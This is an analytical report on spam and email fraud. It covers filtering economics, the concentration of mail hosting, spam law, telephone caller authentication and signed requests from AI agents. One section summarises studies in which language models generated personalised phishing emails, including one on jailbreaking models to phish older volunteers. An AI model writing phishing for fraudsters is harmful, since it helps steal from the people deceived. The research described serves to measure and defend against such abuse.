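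People waste time on junk mail and miss important messages because a filter hid them. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, also counts the money spent on filtering services and on server hardware, which needed more than five times the capacity it would have needed without spam. Much of the cost of spam therefore comes from keeping it out, and continues even if the inbox looks clean.

The ratio is only a rough guide. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so the worldwide ratio would be even higher. But *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, puts spammers' revenue at $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67. The estimate of users' costs also multiplies the number of messages that get past filters by an assumed cost per message, which nobody can observe directly.

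Rao and Reiley recommend making spam more expensive to sell, for instance through legal action against payment processing. In a passage quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, they put the going price of sending spam at $20 to $50 per million messages and argue that higher operating costs could make many campaigns unprofitable.

### Why charging for mail failed

Charging for each message seems like the natural remedy. A charge of a thousandth of a cent would cost a spammer $10 per million messages, more than Storm's pharmacy spam earned per million. Someone who sends 30 emails a day would pay about 11 cents a year.

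Email stamps are hard to introduce because neither senders nor receivers have a reason to go first. A receiver that refuses unstamped mail while few people buy stamps will lose nearly all its legitimate mail, and senders have no reason to buy stamps until receivers require them. SPF and DKIM had less of this problem because a receiver can use a signature when there is one and rely on other evidence otherwise. Somebody would also have to issue the stamps, catch people who reused them and settle tiny debts between the operators of many independent mail servers.

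Stamps would also often charge the wrong person. A spammer who controls a family's computer can spend the family's stamps. Non-profits and free mailing lists would pay for every subscriber, one of the objections to American internet providers' 2007 plans for paid delivery. A criminal who sends 1,000 targeted messages would pay only one cent. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) warns in its abstract that proposals to end spam may overlook spammers' ability to adapt.

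Some computer scientists proposed that senders pay with computing time instead. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor described the idea in 1992, and Adam Back's Hashcash program put it into practice in 1997. Before sending, the computer must solve a puzzle tied to that message, which in simplified form is:

```
Find a number n such that hash(recipient, date, n) begins with k zero bits

Sender's work:     about 2^k attempts on average
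Receiver's check:  1 attempt
```

A hash is effectively unpredictable, so the sender can only try one number after another, which takes about a million attempts when k is 20. The scheme requires no payments, but a spammer needs a new solution for each person because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle.

In *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton tested the idea of requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. They calculated how hard the puzzle must be to make spam unprofitable and, separately, how hard it must be to restrain spammers who use hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. Data from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending as much mail as they did.

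Storm's figures, published four years later, illustrate the problem. The pharmacy campaign used 31,348 hijacked computers, which sent an average of about 11,100 messages each. With a ten-second puzzle for every message, each computer would have needed about 31 hours of work over 26 days. The researchers probably saw only part of what each machine sent, so the true burden would have been heavier, but the spammers weren't paying for the electricity. An honest mailing list with a million subscribers and one computer would need 116 days to send a single issue.

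### Mail that passes the checks

Spammers can authenticate their mail too, as Google's 2006 figures and IIJ's 2024 report both showed, so authentication did not drive them out of email. Neither source shows what share of today's spam passes authentication. Gmail and Outlook.com now refuse or penalise much unauthenticated mail, which gives spammers who want to reach their users more reason to set up authentication records.

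A look-alike domain has no reputation at first, so a fraudster may prefer to take over somebody else's account. Mail from a supplier's real account benefits from the domain's good history and may continue a conversation the victim remembers. The receiver then has to notice something odd in the request itself, such as a change of bank details.

Spammers can also send through legitimate mailing companies. A spammer who opens or steals an account at a newsletter service can send from the same servers as its honest customers, so a receiver that blocks those servers also loses the newsletters. The mailing company knows which customer sent each message, so it can close only the spammer's account.

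A criminal whose fraud gets past the mail filter still needs somewhere to receive the money. According to the FBI, a Missouri pensioner buying a property in March 2025 received a compromised email in the title company's name, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. An FBI team asked the banks to freeze the receiving account. The next month, a city government in Oregon fell for another fraud and sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the transfer. Across the 3,900 cases it took on that year, the FBI team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal.

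Other frauds avoid email from the start. Criminals who sell fake cryptocurrency investments typically make contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps, then move the conversation to a messaging service. The FBI counted $7.2 billion in losses to these frauds in 2025, more than twice the figure for business email compromise. It is unclear whether better mail filters pushed any fraudsters towards text messages, since phones and dating apps would have attracted them anyway.

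### Did filtering leave only the costly frauds?

The break-even arithmetic suggests that filtering removed cheap, high-volume abuse and left costly, targeted abuse. If so, losses from business email compromise should have held up while bulk spam declined. The FBI's figures for three years fit that pattern, but only loosely. The averages and the last row are calculated from its totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
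|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints of business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
| Complaints of phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Business email compromise as a share of all reported losses | 24% | 17% | 15% |

Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives a total for 2022 to 2024 that implies losses of slightly under $2.8 billion in 2022. Losses have therefore stayed near $3 billion for four years, during which Google, Yahoo and Microsoft tightened their rules for bulk senders. As expected from the arithmetic, those rules had little obvious effect on business email compromise. But losses did not surge either, and the average loss fell by 10 per cent in two years. The average would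 probably have risen if filters were pushing criminals towards ever more valuable targets.

The drop in phishing complaints offers tentative further support, since phishing is more common and causes smaller losses. It accounted for 19 per cent of all complaints in 2025 but only 1 per cent of losses. The FBI's category also covers text messages and phone calls, however, and each complaint is assigned only one crime type, so a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent payment may be counted under another type.

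Changes in reporting may explain much of the trend. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while the total for all ages fell by more than a third. No plausible change in filtering would make phishing 17 times as common among older people and much rarer among everyone else. More likely, different people began to report it, or the FBI changed how it recorded ages or classified complaints. Business email compromise complaints could have risen for similar reasons, without any increase in fraud.

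Targeted fraud also had reasons to grow that were unrelated to spam filtering. Companies arrange more payments by email than they once did, and a wire transfer moves a large sum quickly. According to CyberScoop, wire transfers made up most of the fraud from business email compromise in 2025. Pharmacy spammers, meanwhile, lost not only readers but also the merchant accounts they used to accept card payments.

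There is good evidence that filtering left targeted fraud largely untouched, but not that filtering caused the fraud. Researchers could test this better by following the same offenders over time, or by comparing fraud losses at similar companies before and after some of them improved their filters. Bulk spam still makes up nearly half of email by Kaspersky's count.

### Spam written by AI

Targeted mail costs more than bulk mail because convincing messages are expensive to write, and language models lower that cost. If a tailored message costs five cents instead of the $5 assumed earlier, a fraudster needs only one success in about 2.5 million messages to break even and can afford to target ordinary people.

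Spammers have taken up language models quickly. Hao and colleagues estimated in *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2025) that by April 2025 AI had written about half of the spam in their sample, but only about 14 per cent of the business email compromise messages. They used software that detects AI-written text from statistical signs. To estimate how often it mistook human writing for AI writing, they ran it on messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. Such software cannot easily distinguish a message that a model composed from one that a criminal wrote and a model corrected for its English.

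These figures do not show whether AI-written spam evades filters more often than other spam, because the sample contained only messages that the security company Barracuda's systems had already detected. If AI helps spam get through, those messages would be missing from the sample, and the true share of spam written by AI would be higher. Testing this would require a random sample of all messages sent, including spam that the filter wrongly delivered.

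Laboratory studies address the question more directly but leave out much of what a real filter does. *SpearBot* (2024) reports that 1,000 personalised phishing emails its system generated about invented people passed various automated detectors at a high rate. A large mailbox provider also considers who sent a message and how that sender has behaved before, and better wording does not improve the reputation of a newly registered domain.

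AI can make a message more personal, which matters once it arrives. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails that models wrote using people's social media posts with real phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Language models acting as judges found personal details in 75 to 92 per cent of the AI-written emails, depending on the model, but in only 8.6 per cent of the real emails they classed as spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person). Criminals evidently made little use of personal details, though the comparison does not show how many more people they would deceive by using more.

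In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work but not that it works better than human-written phishing. Several more steps would also have to follow a click before a victim lost anything.

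Heiding and Lermen argue that a model can make every phishing email different, which weakens filters that look for known text. They see more promise in verifying senders and checking the identity of people who register domains. Filters have faced a cruder version of this problem since at least 2008, when the Storm botnet was automatically varying the text of its spam.

Few victims of business email compromise report that AI played a part. In 2025 only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned it, and these accounted for $30 million, or 1 per cent, of the losses. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far scammers used AI. The same is probably true of business email compromise, because a finance clerk who receives a fluent email from a supplier cannot easily tell whether AI wrote it.

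## What did filtering cost legitimate senders, and did law do better?

Stricter filtering has made it harder for small organisations to run their own mail servers, and American law gives senders almost no way to challenge a provider that blocks them by mistake. Laws against spam did little by themselves, because most spammers ignored them and investigators could rarely identify the people responsible.

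### Fewer companies host more of the mail

Any organisation with a domain can receive mail on its own server, and this was once the usual arrangement. The MX records that name each domain's mail server are public, so researchers can measure how this has changed. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) tracked 93,538 popular domains from June 2017 to June 2021. The share that ran their own server fell from 11.7 to 7.9 per cent, while the combined share of the five largest companies rose from 40.1 to 49.0 per cent.

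The name in an MX record can mislead. The MX record for gsipartners.com, for example, listed a mail server under that same domain, but the machine belonged to Google. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked at each server's security certificate and at how the server identified itself when a client connected. They checked this method by hand on 1,200 domains and found that it missed 21. A method that used only the names in MX records was right for 40 per cent of one group of .com domains.

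That weakness also affects Berezin (2026), *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, which reports that 22.4 per cent of popular domains with MX records ran their own server in July 2026, down from 44.6 per cent in 2016. Berezin matches MX names against about 310 known patterns, so he probably counts some hosted domains as independent. This may be why his figure for 2026 is nearly three times the one Liu and colleagues found for 2021. He also had to switch to a different list of popular domains in 2022. The downward trend is more credible than the level, since both studies found it.

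Popular domains also use the largest providers more than other domains do. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) counted 30.3 million domains of all kinds and found much smaller shares for Google and Microsoft:

| Source | Domains | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 93,538 popular | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | The same 93,538 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
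| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 580,537 random .com | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 popular | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| DNS Archive, 2026 | 30.3 million | 12.0% | 9.6% | – |

Google and Microsoft together had 39.3 per cent of popular domains in the 2021 study and 38.6 per cent in Berezin's. These figures show no further growth after 2021, but the studies' lists and methods differ too much to rule it out.

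Counting domains gives a family's domain the same weight as a university's. Toorop's *Who is "really" running email?* instead counted how often users of a public DNS service looked up each mail host. Microsoft's Outlook came first with 14.6 per cent of lookups, followed by domains that ran their own server with 14.4 per cent and Google with 11.1 per cent. Lookups are an imperfect measure of traffic, because a server can cache the answer and send many messages after a single lookup.

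Concentration does not always favour the American companies. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) covers the country domains of Sweden, Estonia, Switzerland, Slovakia and France. The five largest hosts' combined share ranged from 29.1 per cent in Slovakia to 70.1 per cent in Estonia, and the largest host in every country was local. But Outlook was growing in all five countries, and its total across the three with data back to 2020 almost doubled in five years.

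Berezin points out that an outage or a change in filtering at Google or Microsoft now affects more than a third of popular domains at once. Liu and colleagues are also concerned that American authorities can compel American companies to hand over foreign customers' email, wherever the companies store it. They found that in 2021 Google or Microsoft hosted the mail of 65 per cent of the popular Brazilian domains they sampled.

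### Running a small mail server

Suppose Ana's choir wants to send a newsletter from its own server to 200 members who use Gmail. It is far below the threshold for a bulk sender, but Google's *Email sender guidelines* also set requirements for everyone else:

1. The choir's domain must have SPF or DKIM.
2. The server's IP address must have a DNS record that leads to a name, and that name must lead back to the same address.
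3. The server must use an encrypted connection.
4. Messages must follow the standard format.
5. The share of messages that users report as spam must stay below 0.3 per cent.

A competent administrator can meet the first four without much trouble, although the second usually needs help from the company that supplies the IP address. The fifth depends on the readers. If one member of the choir clicks "Report Spam" instead of unsubscribing, that newsletter's spam-report rate is 0.5 per cent.

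The choir may also suffer for what other senders do. Small senders often share an IP address with other customers of the same hosting company, and Google warns that one customer's behaviour affects the reputation of all of them. They also share a sending quota, and when the address reaches it, every domain that uses the address has to stop sending. Google does not accept requests from mailing companies to be put on a list of approved senders.

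Many domain owners treat these requirements as a formality. Berezin found 58,064 popular domains with the same minimal DMARC record, which sets the policy to "none" and gives no address for reports. Such a record may satisfy a rule but does little else.

Meeting every technical requirement does not guarantee delivery. *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) describes a server with SPF, DKIM, DMARC and matching DNS records that got full marks from an online testing service. Fenollosa had also enrolled in Google's and Microsoft's delivery-monitoring programmes. He had been the only user of the server's IP address for ten years and says he never sent spam from it. Large providers still put his mail in spam folders or dropped it without an error message. In September 2022 he gave up and moved his domain to a large provider.

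Fenollosa blames blocklists, some of them private, that cover whole ranges of addresses. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check, because only the receiving companies know why they rejected his mail. A commenter on Berezin's article has a similar problem with two servers he runs for his family. Google usually marks his mail as spam, and Hotmail tells him he is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that this was probably Microsoft's internal list. In his experience, Microsoft's removal request form sometimes produces no answer or a canned one, but it can also get small senders off the list.

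*We Beat Spam — and Now Your Own Mail Server Can't Send Anything* goes further, claiming that mail from any new, correctly configured server will probably land in spam. That is plausible given how reputation systems treat new senders, but the article offers no measurements. VADOSWARE's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest*, a reply to Fenollosa, urges people not to give up. Both halves of its title can be true, because better software can make a server easier to set up while stricter receivers make its mail harder to deliver.

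These accounts show that careful operators can lose mail, but not how often, because people whose servers work well have less reason to write about them. A better test would be to set up identical new servers at many hosting companies, send wanted messages to volunteers and count how many reach the inbox.

Fenollosa proposes a ten-minute ban for a first offence and longer bans for repeated ones. Receivers would also stop blocking whole address ranges, send a daily notice to the administrators of servers whose mail they discard, and offer a way, perhaps for a fee, for honest operators to prove they are legitimate.

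Some of this would also help spammers. A ten-minute ban would hardly affect hijacked machines that send to any one network for only a second or so. Daily notices would tell spammers which of their messages had failed. The appeal procedure seems the most promising, because an honest operator who plans to keep an address for ten years can justify spending much more effort on it than a spammer who will soon abandon it.

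### Did filtering cause the concentration?

Of the popular domains that stopped running their own mail server between 2017 and 2021, more than a quarter moved to Google or Microsoft. The records don't show why they moved, and there are good explanations unrelated to spam.

Other internet services have also become concentrated. Seijsener cites research which found that five American companies host the websites of more than 30 per cent of all domains. Small websites face no equivalent of the spam folder, so price and convenience must be able to produce much concentration by themselves. Local hosts' lead in Europe suggests the same, since many customers probably get a mailbox from the company that sold them a domain. GoDaddy, which sells domains and web hosting, was the largest mail host in the random .com sample, with 29.0 per cent.

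The work of keeping spam out was one reason for organisations to give up their own mail servers. Proofpoint and Mimecast filter a customer's incoming mail before passing it on, and by 2021 both were among the top five mail companies used by popular domains. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, explain that filters which learn from many customers' mail improved as they gathered more data, giving the largest providers an advantage that a small server could not match.

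The other reason was the difficulty of getting mail accepted elsewhere, which led Fenollosa to give up running his own mail server. MX records are a poor guide to this difficulty because they name only the server that receives a domain's mail. An organisation that receives its own mail but pays a mailing company to send its newsletters still looks independent in these records. Fenollosa's trouble was with outgoing mail, but he moved his incoming mail as well.

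Filtering was therefore probably a minor cause for most small domains, whose owners never wanted to run a server. It mattered more to the few who wanted to run one and had the skill. Nobody has measured the two effects separately. One useful test would be to check whether the number of independent servers fell faster after Google and Yahoo tightened their rules in February 2024.

The concentration of email in a few large providers also made some of the defences possible. *We Beat Spam* argues that sender authentication had little effect for years because nobody had enough leverage to make the whole network adopt it. Google and Yahoo had that leverage by 2024 because so many people had moved their mail to them. A thousand small providers could hardly have agreed on the same rules and deadline.

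Gamba and colleagues are more concerned with who can challenge the rules. Operators of early blocklists argued in public about whom to list and how a sender could get off the list, and a receiver who disagreed could use a different one. Large providers now make these decisions with private classifiers, without telling senders why a message failed. The main industry forum, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. Users' inboxes improved during the same period, but the organised ability to contest filtering "collapsed". Gamba and colleagues leave open whether inboxes could have improved without that loss.

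Their contrast between past and present is a little too sharp. Early blocklists also made serious mistakes, and senders who could argue with an operator did not always win. The IETF groups that revised DMARC and are now drafting DKIM2 also work in public. These groups decide how senders can prove their identity, but each provider still decides whose mail reaches the inbox.

### Blocked senders in court

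A sender can sue a blocklist or mailbox provider that refuses to unblock it. In 2006 e360 Insight, an Illinois marketing company, sued Spamhaus in the United States for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus began to defend the case, then withdrew, arguing that an American court had no authority over a British organisation. The court gave e360 a default judgment of about $11.7 million without deciding whether e360 had sent spam.

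Spamhaus did not pay the damages or remove the listing. e360 asked the court to have Spamhaus's domain suspended, which would have disrupted the blocklist for everyone who used it, but the judge refused. In 2007 an appeals court let the default judgment stand but sent the damages back for reconsideration. The lower court reduced them to $27,002 in 2010, and a year later the appeals court reduced them to $3 because e360 had not produced reliable evidence of its losses.

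Spamhaus lost by default, so the case did not settle whether a blocklist operator is liable for a listing. American law strongly protects an operator that does appear in court. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields a provider that, in good faith, restricts access to material it considers "objectionable". The provider does not have to prove that a court or the public would agree. A second clause protects those who give others the technical means to block such material, which can include makers of filtering software.

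e360 met this defence when it sued the internet provider Comcast for blocking its mail. It argued that its messages complied with the federal law on spam. In 2008 a judge dismissed the case and held that a provider may block even lawful mail if it honestly considers it objectionable. Comcast's customers therefore benefited from a stricter standard than the law itself imposed on senders.

The Republican National Committee ran into the same protection when it sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail put nearly all of its messages in the spam folder for a few days at the end of each month, when political fundraising is most productive. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in August 2023. He thought it was a close question, but found that the committee had not alleged enough to show that Google acted in bad faith. After the committee revised its complaint, he dismissed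 it permanently in July 2024, and the committee appealed.

There was some evidence that spam filters treated political parties unequally. Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University sent candidates' emails from the 2020 election to test accounts and found that Gmail put a much larger share of Republican than Democratic messages in spam. Outlook and Yahoo put a larger share of Democratic messages in spam, but the difference was smaller. Gmail's gap narrowed when the researchers' accounts marked messages as wanted or unwanted. Such differences could come from political bias, from the parties' different mailing practices, or from different complaint rates among their recipients.

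In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. He warned that filters which treat the parties' messages differently might violate the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and that the Commission might investigate. Google replied that its filters use signals such as users' spam reports and apply them to all senders regardless of ideology. Ferguson's letter made no finding of a violation, imposed no penalty and required no change to the filters.

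Under the good-faith standard, a blocked sender has to show what motivated the provider, but the evidence is inside the provider's systems, and a case may end before the sender can demand it. Without this protection for providers, any spammer with a lawyer could make blocking expensive. The dispute with Spamhaus over a single listing lasted five years, and a large provider makes billions of blocking decisions a day.

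### What CAN-SPAM required and displaced

Before the United States had a federal spam law, internet providers sued bulk mailers one at a time, so each victory restrained one company while others kept sending. *We Beat Spam* describes the cases against Cyber Promotions, which sent an estimated 30 million messages a day at its peak in 1996. CompuServe, AOL and EarthLink sued, and the company ended up with a court order against it and a $65,000 fine.

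Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act allowed unsolicited commercial email. Coyne explains in Issues in Science and Technology that it prohibited deceptive subject lines and certain ways of collecting addresses and sending mail. Every advertisement had to include a physical address and a way to opt out. The FTC and internet providers mainly enforced the Act, which gave ordinary recipients no right to sue.

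The Act also displaced much of what the states had done. By 2003, 36 states had their own spam laws, which varied a good deal:

| Provision | States | After the federal Act |
|---|---|---|
| A label such as "ADV" in the subject line | 22 | Displaced |
| A right for recipients to sue | 26 | Limited mainly to deceptive messages |
| Consent required before sending | California and Delaware | Displaced |

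Advertisers had complained that they could not follow different rules in each state. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the Act's sponsors, rightly argued that email crosses state borders. A single national rule could have required consent everywhere, but Congress chose a weaker one.

The filtering company MX Logic found that 97 per cent of spam violated the CAN-SPAM Act in 2004, according to Coyne. AOL saw a 10 per cent rise in spam from overseas.

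Congress had also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, like the do-not-call registry opened for telephone numbers in 2003. In June 2004 the Commission advised against it. Telemarketers can check their calling lists against the do-not-call registry, and regulators can penalise those that ignore it. Spammers hid their identities, so the Commission expected them to ignore an email registry with little risk. They might even use it as a directory of working addresses and send people more spam.

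The FTC recommended authentication before a registry. If receivers could reliably tell which domain had sent a message, investigators would have somewhere to start, and the Commission could then reconsider a registry. It held a conference that November to encourage the industry to agree on an authentication standard.

The largest mailbox providers did not require all three checks from bulk senders until twenty years later. An enforceable registry would also need a reliable way to trace a domain to a person or company that a regulator can fine.

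### Would a stricter law have worked?

Coyne thinks the United States gave up too easily. She argues that the internet was governable, but politicians made a series of choices that suited advertisers and then came to look inevitable. The opt-out rule relied on consumers to make unwanted advertising unprofitable by unsubscribing or ignoring it, which does not work when sending another million messages costs almost nothing. The Act gave the FTC new cases to bring but no extra money or staff, and it prevented the states from trying anything stronger.

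Coyne also cites as precedent Congress's 1991 ban on unsolicited fax advertising. The courts upheld the ban because such advertising shifts costs to the recipient and intrudes on private communication, and both reasons apply to email. She accepts that spam was hard to trace and does not claim that the states would have solved the problem completely.

Other countries adopted the consent rule that Congress rejected. The European Union required its members to mandate consent for most marketing email by the end of October 2003. Canada followed in July 2014 with a stricter law that requires businesses to have a recipient's express or implied consent and sets a penalty of up to C$10 million for a violation.

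The Canadian law seems to have changed how businesses behaved. Cloudmark, a filtering company, reported in 2015 that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37 per cent and that Canadians were receiving 29 per cent less email of all kinds. This is one company's before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed in the same months. But the declines are what one would expect, because a consent rule deters companies with a known address and something to lose.

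Canadians still got spam from abroad, and their regulator could rarely do anything about it. The regulator's penalties were also modest in practice. It fined the training company Compu-Finder C$1.1 million in 2015 for sending messages without consent, then reduced the fine to C$200,000 in 2017. Canada's experience tests only part of Coyne's argument, because the law's provision letting recipients sue was suspended by the government before that provision took effect.

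The 97 per cent figure weakens the case for a consent rule, because if nearly all spam already broke a weak law, a stricter one would have made little more of it illegal. Coyne's argument about enforcement is stronger. More investigators, or recipients with a right to sue, might have raised the chance of a spammer facing consequences. They would still have needed to find the spammer or somebody who profited from the spam. The later work on spammers' banks shows one way to do this, by making a purchase and tracing the payment.

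American telephone law is a closer test. It requires consent for most automated marketing calls, provides a do-not-call registry, and lets recipients sue for $500 or more per illegal call. Federal law gave email recipients none of these protections. Illegal automated calls still became a huge problem after internet telephony made calls cheap and let callers display any number.

### Signed telephone calls

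Congress responded in 2019 by ordering telephone carriers to authenticate callers. Since 30 June 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large carriers to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks, while smaller carriers had more time.

The caller's carrier signs a record of the calling number, the number called and the time, and the recipient's carrier checks the signature. The signing carrier also chooses one of three levels:

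| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network |

Carriers must also register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how they prevent illegal calls. The FCC notifies a carrier whose registration is deficient and gives it time to correct the problem or explain itself. If the carrier does neither, the FCC can remove it from the database, and other carriers must stop accepting its calls within two business days. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers at once. Removal cuts a carrier off from nearly the whole American network, whereas an email receiver can block a sender only from its own users.

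YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated that Americans still received 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, compared with 58.5 billion in 2019 and 50.5 billion in 2021. These totals include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders, so they are a poor measure of fraud. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, which is more encouraging, although people may have stopped reporting them.

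Many calls still lose their signature when they pass through older equipment that cannot carry it. A signature also does not show that a call is legitimate, since a fraudster can rent a real number and get an A-level attestation from a careless carrier. The owners of a carrier that the FCC has removed from the database may try to return under a new company name, which requires a $100 filing fee.

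## What would the same checks look like for AI agents?

A website that receives a request from an AI agent is in much the same position as a mail server was before sender authentication. It can see the connecting machine's IP address and the name the client gives in a line called User-Agent, but a client can give any name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let the operator of an agent or any other automated web client (a "bot") sign its requests so that the site can check where they came from, roughly as DKIM does for email. Agents still lack most of what email later added to DKIM, such as published policies, reports and shared blocklists.

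*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the main draft of the standard, explains why IP addresses are poor evidence. An agent's operator often rents machines from a cloud company, so the address belongs to that company, and an earlier tenant may have ruined its reputation. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Agreeing on a password with each site is impractical for an agent that may visit any site on the web.

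Sites have a lot of automated traffic to sort. *Web Bot Auth*, Nottingham's slides for a July 2025 IETF meeting, quotes an estimate from Imperva, which sells protection against bots, that bots produced 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024 and that malicious bots produced 37 per cent. The IETF's minutes (2025) give a figure of 30 per cent for traffic that was neither human nor from a browser. None of these figures shows how much of the traffic came from AI agents.

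### One signed request, step by step

Suppose a company at agent.example runs a travel assistant, and Ben asks it to look up the fare from York to Leeds at trains.example. Before the assistant can sign anything, the company creates a key pair, as it would for DKIM, and publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard address on its own website:

```
https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory

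{"keys": [{"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "use": "sig",
           "kid": "poqkLGiymh...", "x": "JrQLj5P_89..."}]}
```

The string after "x" is the public key, and the string after "kid" is its fingerprint, which anyone can calculate from the key. Both are cut short here. The assistant then sends this request:

```
GET /fares/york-leeds HTTP/1.1
Host: trains.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
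Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                       "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
                 keyid="poqkLGiymh...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOwHd...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the address where the site can find the key. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, which here are the site's name ("@authority"), the type of request ("@method", here GET, used to fetch a page), the page's path and the Signature-Agent address. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The assistant signed the request at noon Greenwich time on 1 December 2026, and the signature expires five minutes later. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

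The railway's site then checks the request:

1. It reads the three signature lines and confirms that the signature has not expired.
2. It takes the address from Signature-Agent and fetches the key directory there over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches "keyid".
4. It writes out the signed parts as they appear in the request it received and checks the signature against that text.
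5. It classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and applies its own rules.

A request is unverified if, for example, the site cannot reach the directory. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat the lack of verification as one piece of evidence among several, since a failed fetch proves nothing about the sender. When a fetch fails, a site must also keep any key it has already stored. Otherwise an outage at agent.example would make every site reject the company's agents at once.

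In step 3, the site has to look up the key by both fingerprint and address. If it searched by fingerprint alone, a fraudster could publish his own key at his own address and wait for the site to store it. He could then sign a request with that key and put agent.example in the Signature-Agent line. The site would find a matching key and credit the request to agent.example. The company could not stop this by changing its keys, because the site would never fetch the company's directory.

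Most parts of the request have a counterpart in DKIM:

| Signed web request | DKIM | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Private key | None |
| Key directory on a website | Public key in a DNS record | The site fetches a file from the web |
| Signature-Agent | Signing domain | Can be a full web address |
| keyid | Selector | Calculated from the key, not chosen by its owner |
| @authority | None | Ties the signature to one destination |
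| @method and @path, both optional | Signed header lines | Describe an action, not a message |
| Fingerprint of the body, optional | Hash of the body | DKIM always includes it |
| expires | Expiry time, optional | Compulsory for agents |

Web Bot Auth avoids the worst of DKIM's replay problem because the signature includes its destination. A criminal who copies the assistant's signature from a request to trains.example cannot use it at a hotel's site, but he may be able to reuse it at trains.example. The standard requires the signature to cover at least the site's name and the Signature-Agent address. If it covered nothing else, he could make bookings in the company's name until it expired. The signature in the example also covers the type of request and the path, so he could only request the same page again, and only for five minutes.

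Some engineers want stronger protection against copying. Patton (2025) of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, told another IETF group that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the signature might not be secure enough. They proposed tying it to a single encrypted connection, so that a copy would fail on any other. Meunier and Major keep the signature independent of the connection so that it still works when another server relays the request, which is common because many sites receive their traffic through a protective service.

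A stolen key is harder to deal with. The company can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. In Meunier and Major's example, sites may keep a copy for a day, so a thief could keep signing for up to a day after the company removes the key.

### What the site still does not know

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register trains-assistant.example, publish a key there and pass every check, as he can with a look-alike domain in email, and he can later drop that address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for "honest clients that want to be recognised". The signature also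 doesn't identify the model behind the agent, so an operator can sign requests from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

The site also learns nothing about Ben. If the assistant has a million users and one of them uses it to post abusive reviews, that person's requests come from the same address as everyone else's. The company could give each user a key, but sites could then track people from one visit to the next. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or product instead.

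Often more than one company handles a request. The assistant may work through a remote browser that another firm rents out, and both can sign. The browser's signature then covers the assistant's signature and every part of the request that the assistant had signed, a little like the chain of custody in DKIM2. It shows that the browser company passed on a request with the assistant's signature attached, but not that the assistant had asked it to. Meunier and Major leave rules for that kind of delegation to a later document.

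### What email has and agents lack

Web Bot Auth has no counterpart to DMARC's published policy. The company at agent.example has no way to announce that all its agents sign their requests, or to ask sites to refuse unsigned requests made in its name. Meunier and Major write that a site that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". Email receivers were in the same position after DKIM but before DMARC.

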